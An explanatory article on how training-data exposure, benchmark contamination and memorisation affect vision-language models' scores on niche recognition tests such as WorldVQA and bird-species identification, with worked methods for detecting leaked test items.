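In *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training*, Ging, Walter and colleagues (2025) used search engines to collect 33 million images of about 135,000 things, including many animals and plants. They used a copy-detection encoder to remove copies of test images, then trained the same kind of model on different parts of the collection.

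| Training images | 10,000 species (iNaturalist 2021) | 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 26.1% | 79.5% |
| Everything except living organisms | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| Only living organisms | 28.6% | 83.2% |

The model did well on both tests when its training data included pictures of living organisms but no copies of the test photos, and it could identify almost no species when those pictures were left out. Its skill therefore comes almost entirely from concept exposure rather than contamination, although photos from the same websites as the test photos may have helped a little.

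A version of the model that divides each image into smaller patches, and needs nearly three times as much computation to train, scored 32.0% on the 10,000 species. The best general model in the comparison, which was much larger and had trained on 5 billion images, scored 25.1%. The number of images showing the right subjects made the difference, so a developer who deliberately gathers pictures of birds can make a model surprisingly good at recognizing rare ones without using the test.

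The researchers also trained on smaller shares of the collection, starting at one sixteenth. Each doubling up to the full collection added between 4 and 7 points on the 10,000 species, a nearly log-linear relation. On the 200 birds, the gains shrank from 20 points for the first doubling to 5 for the last, as accuracy approached 80%. The relation is therefore closest to log-linear in the middle of the accuracy range and flattens near the top.

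In another test, Ging and colleagues removed 400 rare species from their lists of subjects and search terms. Their model still identified 47.1% of the photos of those species. Pictures of some of them may have turned up in searches for other things. Related species probably helped too, because the model chose from a list of 400 names, and the names could include the scientific classification. A VLM that has to name a bird without a list of options would get much less help from knowing its relatives.

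#### When the web count is no longer the training count

Developers can also use rare pictures more often. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-Training*, sort training images into clusters of similar pictures and choose how many to draw from each:

share of cluster *i* = *cᵢ*^α / (sum of *c*^α over all clusters)

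Here *cᵢ* is the number of images in the cluster. With α = 1, each cluster keeps its natural share, and with α = 0, all clusters get the same share. The researchers use α = 0.2, so a cluster of a million images supplies about four times as many training examples as a cluster of a thousand (1,000^0.2 ≈ 4), instead of a thousand times as many.

With the same amount of training, this raised accuracy on "Let It Wag!" from 36.2% with random sampling to 46.5%. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by only 3 points, from 66.2% to 69.2%.

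Liang and colleagues say several studies have found the log-linear relation, and their result fits it, since rare subjects improved most when they got a larger share of training. But their result also means that a count from the web can badly understate how much a recent model learned about a rare subject, so such a model could beat the old predictions without any contamination. The method may also increase memorisation, because it fills out small clusters by repeating their images. If a test photo of a fairy pitta is in one of these clusters, the model may train on it many more times than on a photo of a pigeon.

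### WorldVQA

The most relevant recent test is *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its 3,500 questions each ask for the name of something in a picture. They cover nine categories, including nature, products, vehicles, logos and public figures, and 36% are in Chinese. The pictures contain no text that gives away the answer. Answers must be specific, so "dog" is wrong for a Bichon Frise.

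Ten annotators chose subjects that ranged from famous to very obscure and found pictures of them on the web. To limit contamination, the team used a copy-detection encoder to compare the pictures with LAION and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They discarded any picture with a similarity above 0.95 and replaced it with a still from a video. Gemini 3 Pro then checked whether each picture supported its answer, and a person who didn't know the answer tried the question.

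These precautions are better than most, but they leave gaps. The search didn't cover developers' private data, and a threshold of 0.95 can miss edited copies. The video stills are safer than web photos, though some developers also train on video. Moonshot published the whole test in February 2026, so the training data for any model trained since then may include complete items.

#### How the difficulty was set

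The team gave every candidate item to five leading models, which the paper doesn't name. They threw out items that all five got right and sorted the rest into easy (three or four models succeeded), medium (one or two) and hard (none). They then discarded some of the easy items at random. In the final test, 31% of the items are easy, 41% are medium and 28% are hard.

To check whether the hard items show rarer things, Zhou and colleagues looked up each subject's frequency rank in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, an openly documented counterpart to CLIP's dataset. Easy subjects clustered among the most common terms, while medium and hard ones tended to be rarer. They conclude that the difficulty comes from scarce knowledge rather than unclear pictures. Their graphs support a link with rarity, but the paper gives no correlation figure, and a subject can be both rare and hard to tell from its relatives.

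Selecting items by model failure also makes the overall scores hard to interpret. If easy items are those that three or four of the five models got right, the five models' average score on the final test must be at least

0.31 × 60% + 0.41 × 20% ≈ 27%

and at most

0.31 × 80% + 0.41 × 40% ≈ 41%.

The team fixed the mix of items after testing the models, so no model would have reached 50% however much the models knew. The result is therefore weak evidence of what share of the world's things models can recognise. The selection is also unfair to the five models, because each of them failed every hard item by definition, while an equally good sixth model would probably have got some right.

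#### Scores in February and July

The first columns below come from Zhou and colleagues. The others come from *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's page about a newer model, and give scores for a version of the test called WorldVQA ForceAnswer.

| February 2026 | Score | July 2026 (ForceAnswer) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | Claude Fable 5 | 56.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | Kimi K3 | 51.0% |
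| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | GPT-5.5 | 38.5% |

The February scores exclude questions about people, which many models refuse to answer. About 3,000 questions remain, giving each score a standard error of 0.9 points, so Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were practically tied. Both did better on sports (59% and 65%) than on nature (45% and 41%). Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how much material there is on the web about each subject.

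The two halves of the table aren't directly comparable. The name "ForceAnswer" suggests that models had to answer every question, but that would probably make little difference. GPT-5.2 declined 5.4% of the questions in February, and answering those at its usual success rate would have added 1.6 points. OpenAI's score rose by much more than that, from 28.0% to 41.8%. The rise could come from better recognition, training aimed at this kind of task or exposure to the published test, and it isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone.

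LLM Reference's *WorldVQA* (2026), a page of reported results, lists 53.0% for ByteDance's Seed2.1-Pro in October and 49.4% for a Meta model with tools. Because the settings differ so much, the list can't be used as a ranking.

#### The company's own model

Everyone who wrote the paper works at Moonshot, which makes Kimi. Some of the subjects came from the company's internal word lists, and others came from Kimi and GPT. If Moonshot also used those lists to gather training pictures, Kimi would have had an advantage even without training on any test items. There is no public evidence that Moonshot did this. Gemini 3 Pro may also have had an advantage, because it checked whether the test pictures were clear enough.

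Some results are evidence against favouritism. GPT also helped to choose subjects, yet GPT-5.2 scored only 28.0%. In Moonshot AI's own table from July, a competitor's model scored nearly six points higher than Kimi K3.

### Plotting accuracy against frequency

Anyone with a niche test can use these ideas to look for suspicious scores. Suppose a test has 40 bird species with 25 photos of each. The tester counts captions for each species in a public dataset, plots the model's accuracy against the logarithm of the count, and fits a line:

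accuracy = 10 + 15 × log₁₀(*n*)

Five of the 40 species might look like this:

| Species | Captions | Expected | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mute swan | 100,000 | 85% | 88% | +3 |
| Hoopoe | 10,000 | 70% | 64% | −6 |
| Bank swallow | 1,000 | 55% | 16% | −39 |
| Fairy pitta | 100 | 40% | 44% | +4 |
| A rare antbird | 10 | 25% | 76% | +51 |

The fairy pitta is obscure to most people, but its score is about what we would expect from its frequency, so it needs no special explanation. The antbird, however, is more than four standard deviations above the line if the 40 differences have a standard deviation of 12 points. Three is a reasonable cut-off because, if the differences follow a bell curve, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of 40 ordinary species lands that far above the line. The tester should fit the line without the suspicious species, which would otherwise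 pull it upwards.

The next step is to check the count, which doesn't have to be exact because an error by a factor of two would shift the expected score by only 4.5 points (15 × log₁₀ 2). For the antbird to fall on the line, the true count would have to be about 25,000 instead of 10. A forgotten synonym or a developer's own collection of bird photos could account for even that large a gap. The antbird might also look like no other bird, which would make it easier to learn from a few pictures. If neither explanation holds up, it's worth tracing its 25 photos and testing the model on new ones.

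The bank swallow is far below the line. The most likely reason is that the model answers "sand martin", another name for the same bird, and the test marks this as wrong.

The plot can miss contamination that affects every species. Suppose the model trained on all 1,000 test photos with their names, and so correctly identifies 30% of the photos it would otherwise get wrong. Accuracy would rise from 25% to 47.5% for one species and from 85% to 89.5% for another. No species would stand out, but the line would be flatter, rising 10.5 points per tenfold increase instead of 15. A flatter line is only weak evidence of contamination, because giving rare subjects a larger share of training, as Liang and colleagues do, would also flatten it. A second plot with new photos of the same 40 species can help distinguish the two causes, because the line should become steeper again only if the model had memorised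 the test photos.

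## What a high or a low score shows about training and memorisation

The number of leaked items limits how much memorisation can raise a score. If a model scores much higher on a published test than on fresh images, simple arithmetic gives the number of items that must have leaked for memorisation to explain the difference.

### How large the leak would have to be

Suppose that a share *s* of the items leaked and that the model recalls all of them. On the rest it has the accuracy *a* that it would have on fresh images. Then

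score = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *a*,

which gives

*s* = (score − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

If a model scores 80% on a published bird test and 50% on equally difficult fresh photos, at least (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 60% of the items must have leaked.

The true figure would be higher, because recall is rarely perfect. If the model recalls only a share *r* of the leaked items and treats the others like fresh ones, the formula becomes

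*s* = (score − *a*) / (*r* × (1 − *a*)).

If *r* is 80%, three-quarters of the items must have leaked. If *r* is 60%, all of them must have leaked, and if *r* is any lower, no amount of leakage could explain the score.

Results from earlier sections give rough values for *r*. It was about 97% for Qwen2-VL after three passes of ordinary fine-tuning on MMStar, but about zero for LLaVA after one pass over a large mixture that included RealWorldQA. For OpenCLIP, *r* would be about 30% if memorisation caused its whole lead on photos with a close match in its training data, and lower otherwise. At an *r* of 30%, leaking the entire test would raise a score from 50% to only 65%. Accidental exposure on the web therefore doesn't explain a 30-point gap well, unless the model trained on the photos many times. Larger models may recall more, since *MultiMem* (2026) found that larger CLIP models memorised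 more of the same training data.

A record of where the photos came from can tighten the limit. If only 40 of 100 photos were online with their names before the model's release, recalling all 40 and getting half of the other 60 right would give a score of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%.

A small leak raises the score more when the model would otherwise score low, as is often the case on niche tasks. Going from 10% to 40% is also a 30-point gain, but only 33% of the items need to have leaked to produce it.

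These figures are uncertain because the scores used to calculate them are uncertain. With 100 published and 100 fresh photos, the 95% range around the 60% estimate runs from about 38% to 74%. The fresh photos may also be harder than the published ones. If an uncontaminated model would score 60% on the published photos, the share of them that would need to have leaked falls to 50%.

### What each explanation predicts

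Leaks are only one reason for a high score. The table shows what to expect on an open-ended naming test if each of five explanations were the only cause.

| Check | Leaked items | Source overlap | Concept exposure | Task training | Clues outside the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the training data | Test photos with names | Other photos from the same source | Other photos of the species | Many similar practice questions | Nothing in particular |
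| No picture | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | High if the prompt contains the clue |
| Clean file, no search tools | No change | No change | No change | No change | Score falls |
| Different bird pasted in | Often the old name | Old name if the setting is distinctive | New name | New name | Old name if the clue remains |
| Fresh photos, same photographers | Score falls | No change | No change | No change | Score falls if the clue is gone |
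| Fresh photos, other photographers | Score falls | Score falls | No change | No change | Score falls if the clue is gone |
| Traces in an open-weight model | Weak signal at best | Weak, misleading signal | No signal | No signal | No signal |
| Accuracy against caption count | Some rare species far above the line | Some species above the line | Close to the line | Whole line higher | No link with the count |
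| Gain over an older model on neighbouring tasks | Small | Small | Depends on the data | Small | Small |

Testing on fresh photos is the best way to separate the explanations, especially with two sets from different photographers. Testing on neighbouring tasks can then help to distinguish exposure to the concept from training on the task. Most real scores have several causes, so if a score falls by five points on fresh photos, leaks may have added five points to a score that comes mainly from ordinary learning.

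### A worked case with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model names 80 of the 100 birds in a test built from iNaturalist photos. The tester considers three possible main causes of the score and first gives leaked photos a probability of 20%, source overlap 20% and concept exposure 60%. After each result, the tester multiplies each cause's probability by how likely the result would be if that were the main cause, then rescales the three probabilities to add up to 100%.

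| After this result | Leaked photos | Source overlap | Concept exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks yet | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 30 test photos turn up in a public dataset with their names | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| The model scores 1% without pictures | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| It scores 62% on fresh photos by other people | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| It scores 78% on fresh photos by the original photographers | 15% | 76% | 9% |

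The tester judges the first result twice as likely if leaks are the main cause (60% against 30%). The second result doesn't favour any of the three explanations, because all of them predict it. The tester gives the third result a 50% probability if leaks or source overlap is the main cause, but only 2% if concept exposure is, because birdwatchers found the two sets equally hard.

At this point the odds are nearly two to one in favour of leaks. But if the model had memorised particular photos, it should also do worse on new photos by the same people. It scores 78% on those, about 2.5 standard errors above the 62% expected under leaks. The tester gives this result a probability of 5% under leaks and 50% under the other two explanations, so the odds become about six to one against leaks. The model had apparently learned something about these photographers' pictures, such as their favourite locations.

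The probabilities for each result are judgements, and changing the last 5% to 20% would raise the probability of leaks from 15% to 42%. Multiplying them also assumes that the results are independent under each explanation, which isn't quite true because both comparisons with fresh photos use the same published score.

### Low scores and missing images

A low score is not a reliable sign that a model never trained on images like those in the test, because scores are only loosely linked to training on similar images. Radford and colleagues reported in 2021 that CLIP correctly identified 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic test on which guessing would give about 10%. Yet when they searched CLIP's training data, they found almost no images that resembled MNIST digits.

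CLIP's developers treated its 88% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits as a failure, because logistic regression, a simple classifier, does better using only raw pixels. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the problem of generalising to unfamiliar data and mostly avoids it by training on so much. CLIP had learned to read digitally rendered text, which was common in its training data, so the digits themselves weren't new to it. A model can therefore do fairly well on a kind of image it has hardly trained on, if it has learned the subject in another form.

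A model can also do badly on images it trained on. The caption may not have contained the answer, as with many of CLIP's Country211 photos. Or the model may have trained on the photo with the correct name only once, among hundreds of millions of others, and retained nothing usable.

#### Names the model knows only from text

A model may also know a name from text without connecting it to a picture. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) asked seven VLMs the same questions twice, once with the subject named in the text and once with it only shown in an image. One LLaVA model could recall facts about Stonehenge from its name but not from a photo alone.

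Making models larger doesn't seem to close this gap. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), moving from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to the 27-billion one improved text descriptions of cultural items by about 29 points but recognition in pictures by only 11. For Qwen3-VL, a similar increase in size improved descriptions by 21 points and recognition by less than 2. Whether a model could describe an item was a poor predictor of whether it could recognise it. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a similar gap after training models on either descriptions or images of made-up personas.

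A model trained on several field guides may still fail to name a fairy pitta in a photo. A tester can check for this by giving the model the name and asking what the bird looks like. A good description would show that the name was in the training data, but not whether photos of the bird were.

Uneven training data can produce uneven scores within one test. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA true-or-false questions about 200 bird species. Its accuracy ranged from nearly 90% for some species to about 30% for others. The lower figure is worse than guessing, which suggests that LLaVA systematically confused those birds with other species. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of examples per species, it did well on all of them. Yu, Peng and colleagues conclude that uneven data caused the differences, not that some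 birds were harder to recognise.

They also found almost no mention of these species in LLaVA's training data and inferred that the unevenness came from its language model. But LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, whose private training data may well include many of the birds.

### How many missing names a model can recover

A model that fails to name something may still have the relevant knowledge but not use it. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four VLMs that write out their reasoning before they answer, using 1,257 questions that ask for a fact about something in a picture without naming it. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from misidentifying the subject. When given the name instead of the picture, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. The name alone would therefore have fixed about 65% of all the errors (76.3% × 84.9%).

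They then tried to help the models find the names themselves. They chose questions that a model had answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts, so it evidently knew the answer. They took reasoning that had led to a wrong name, inserted a sentence just before that name first appeared, and let the model continue. A distinctive clue, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised accuracy by 13.3 points compared with inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1 points. A clue inserted after the model had proposed the wrong name still raised accuracy by 7.2 points.

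These clues were unusually good because GPT-6.1 Sol had the answer when it wrote them, and a filter kept only those that let another model identify the subject without the picture. Some of the 13.3 points may therefore come from the text of the clues. The choice of questions also excluded every subject the models never named in eight attempts, and missing knowledge would be most common among those subjects.

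Training the models to look for clues on their own achieved much less. The researchers' method, ClueRL, uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for correct answers and for the part of the reasoning that states a clue.

| Average on three naming tests | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Rewarding correct answers only | 33.8% | 36.8% |
| ClueRL | 34.5% | 37.7% |

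The gains of 1.9 and 2.1 points can't come from new knowledge about the test subjects, because the researchers had removed those subjects from the training data. Both models must already have held some knowledge that they weren't using. But the training recovered only about 3% of the names that each model had missed.

Min and colleagues present their work as a complement to WorldVQA, which attributes failures to models' scarce knowledge of rare things. On WorldVQA's English questions, ClueRL raised the smaller model's score from 17.5% to 19.0% and the larger model's from 20.5% to 22.3%. Most of the failures remained, which fits the scarcity explanation, although a better method might correct more of them.

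It is worth asking a model about each picture more than once. If it says "fairy pitta" in three of eight attempts, a single wrong answer is weak evidence about its training data. Across two of the tests, ClueRL increased the number of pictures that the larger model named correctly in all eight attempts from 693 to 794 out of 2,264. Before ClueRL, the model must have named many of those extra pictures correctly only some of the time.

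### When the test itself lowers the score

Some low scores have little to do with what a model knows, and refusals are the easiest cause to measure. *SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts unanswered questions separately from wrong answers. One version of ByteDance's Doubao answered 39.7% of the questions correctly and left 20.8% unanswered, while a version of InternVL2.5 answered 42.9% correctly and left 5.4% unanswered. Of the questions they attempted, Doubao got 50.1% right and InternVL2.5 got 45.3%. Counting only attempted questions favours a model that skips the ones it would get wrong, so both accuracy figures are worth reporting.

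Image quality also matters, and *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) treats it as a cause of error separate from failed recognition and missing facts. If software shrinks a photo from 4,000 pixels wide to 400, a bird 300 pixels wide shrinks to 30. Cropping the photo around the bird before sending it to the model would show whether size was the problem.

The required answer can also be more precise than the model can give. In the study by Yu and colleagues, InternVL3 got 99.8% of multiple-choice questions right when it only had to recognise a bird as a bird, 90.8% when it had to identify the genus, and 61.2% when it had to identify the species. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) examined 100 subjects that the VLM Pixtral-12B had failed to identify and found many answers that were close but imprecise, such as "Jackson County" for a town in Wisconsin.

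#### Answer format and batches

How a test collects answers can change the score more than most leaks would. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs the full list of 1,000 ImageNet categories. LLaVA-OneVision scored 42.6% when it answered with a category's name and 7.7% when it had to give the category's number. Its score also fell to 27.2% when each request contained ten photos instead of one.

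Grouping photos by category can also raise scores. Qwen3-VL scored 63.5% when the ten photos in a request came from random categories and 77.0% when they all came from the same category, because it tended to give the whole batch one label. The order of photos in a bird test sorted by species would reveal some of the answers in the same way.

Multiple-choice scores depend on which wrong options are offered. GPT-4o scored 99.6% when the wrong options were chosen at random and 90.7% when they were categories that another classifier often confused with the right one.

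#### Wrong labels

If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error. Correcting ImageNet's labels raised VLMs' scores by up to 10.8 points. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) adds that label errors make model rankings unstable.

Label errors can be very common in animal photos. The supplement to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* uses an expert's corrections for four members of the weasel family. More than half of the photos labelled "weasel" were mislabelled, and nearly all the "black-footed ferrets" were domestic ferrets. GPT-4o answered "weasel" for 46% of the photos with that label, but for all of the photos that the expert confirmed were weasels.

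Wrong labels can also provide evidence about training. The table splits 159 of the photos by whether ImageNet's original label was right and shows how often each model agreed with the expert.

| Model | Original label right (112 photos) | Original label wrong (47 photos) |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 giant (matches images with text) | 92.9% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 74.5% |
| EVA-02 (classifier trained on ImageNet) | 90.2% | 57.4% |
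| EfficientNet-L2 (classifier trained on ImageNet) | 91.1% | 55.3% |

The four models did about equally well where the original label was right, but the two ImageNet classifiers did much worse where it was wrong, probably because they had learned the collection's labelling mistakes from its training photos.

The same comparison could work for a niche test. Suppose ten photos in a bird test are mislabelled, and one model repeats the wrong label for seven of them, while equally skilled models do so for two. The first model has probably trained on those labels or on others from the same source. The other models are needed as a control because people usually mistake a bird for one that looks like it, and a model may make the same mistake without having trained on the label.

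### Why learning rare things can require memorisation

So far, memorisation has been something that spoils a test. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model often can't learn rare things well without it. He defines the memorisation of a training example as

P(correct on the example, trained with it) − P(correct on the example, trained without it).

If a model names a pigeon photo correctly 99% of the time when trained on it and 98% of the time when not, it has memorised almost nothing about that photo. If the figures for the only training photo of a rare bird are 95% and 5%, the model has memorised the label.

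Feldman treats the world as a mixture of many small groups, such as bird species or unusual views of a common species. A few groups are common and many are rare, so a training set of *n* examples will contain many groups that appear exactly once. Some of these make up roughly one in *n* of all cases and will probably appear again, while others are so rare that they almost certainly won't.

A model can't determine from a single example whether the group it belongs to will reappear. If the model ignores single examples, it will fail on the groups that do. Memorising them all is the best strategy because it improves performance on those groups and does little harm on the others, even though some of the memorised examples turn out to be useless.

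The cost of not doing so is

extra error ≥ *τ* × (number of single examples the model gets wrong),

where *τ* is the average share of future cases that belong to a group, given that the group appeared once in training. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups, with the frequency of each group proportional to 1 divided by its rank. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their group, and *τ* is about 0.47/*n*. Getting them all wrong would cost 0.17 × 0.47, or 8% of future cases. With ten possible labels, guessing would get a tenth of these right, which leaves about 7%. The best possible error rate in this setting is about 15%, so refusing to memorise would raise it to about 22%.

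Bird names fit the argument well because a model can't work them out. If a training set contains only one labelled photo of a fairy pitta, the model has to retain the link between that photo and the name to recognise any other fairy pitta.

#### Testing the theory

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this on image classifiers. They trained 2,000 models on random 70% samples of ImageNet and 4,000 on samples of CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories. For each training image, they compared the models that had trained on it with those that hadn't.

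About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by 2.6. So the memorised images were slightly more useful than average.

They also found 1,641 pairs of ImageNet images in which one memorised training image raised accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 2.9% of the test images. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, and removing their training images lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in those pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly the whole loss.

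These results support Feldman's theory, but contamination explains part of them. Feldman and Zhang acknowledge that the pairs with the strongest influence, above 40 points, were almost always near-duplicates or photos from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and most of those showed similar-looking subjects from different series. Memorisation seems to have helped with new images too, but the total benefit would be smaller without the duplicates.

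#### How far the argument reaches

Later work suggests that memorised examples can help in new combinations. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, proved this for a simple linear model and tested it on small networks that add up the values of several handwritten characters. Some characters appeared only once in training. Networks that had memorised these characters could handle new sums containing two of them, provided that the networks processed each character separately. Networks that were discouraged from memorising did much worse. These models are much simpler than a VLM, but they show that a model can memorise something and still apply it flexibly.

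However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it's unclear how well the theory applies to typical datasets, and that memorisation can do harm when many labels are wrong.

Web captions are often wrong. *Captured by Captions* found that CLIP models memorised image-caption pairs with incorrect captions more than any others. Removing the 100 most memorised pairs from one training set and retraining improved the model. Removing more than about 400 to 800 hurt performance more than removing pairs at random, probably because the later removals included unusual but correct examples. Training with five captions per image instead of one reduced memorisation slightly and raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.9%. So CLIP memorises more than it needs to, but some of its memorisation helps with rare subjects.

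### Is memorisation cheating?

If Feldman is right, it is a mistake to call memorisation cheating, because a model may need it to recognise a rare bird in new photos. But when the memorised photo is also the test photo, the test is flawed, because a correct answer doesn't show whether the model could name the bird in other photos. "Cheating" is a fair word for knowingly training on test items, but not for collecting them by accident while crawling public web pages.

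The opposing view is that a test should reward only transfer to new images. People use these models on their own photos, so points for recalling old ones don't help them, and a score that includes those points predicts less well how a model will do on their photos. Radford and colleagues warn that a complete leaked copy of a test could "invalidate the evaluation as a meaningful test of generalization". On this view, it doesn't matter how innocent the exposure was or how useful memorisation is during training.

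This seems right as a rule for scoring, and Feldman's argument doesn't conflict with it. He measures error on new cases and defends memorisation only because it reduces that error. If memorising rare birds helps a model in this way, the model will do well on new photos, and the stricter rule won't lower its score.

The rule is harder to apply when the subject is itself an image. Clean pictures of a company's logo are nearly identical, as are straight-on photos of the same painting. A model that recognises a logo because it trained on an almost identical file has learned what a user would want. For such subjects, transfer to new images has to mean recognising them in harder conditions, such as a logo on a creased shirt or a painting seen at an angle from across a room.
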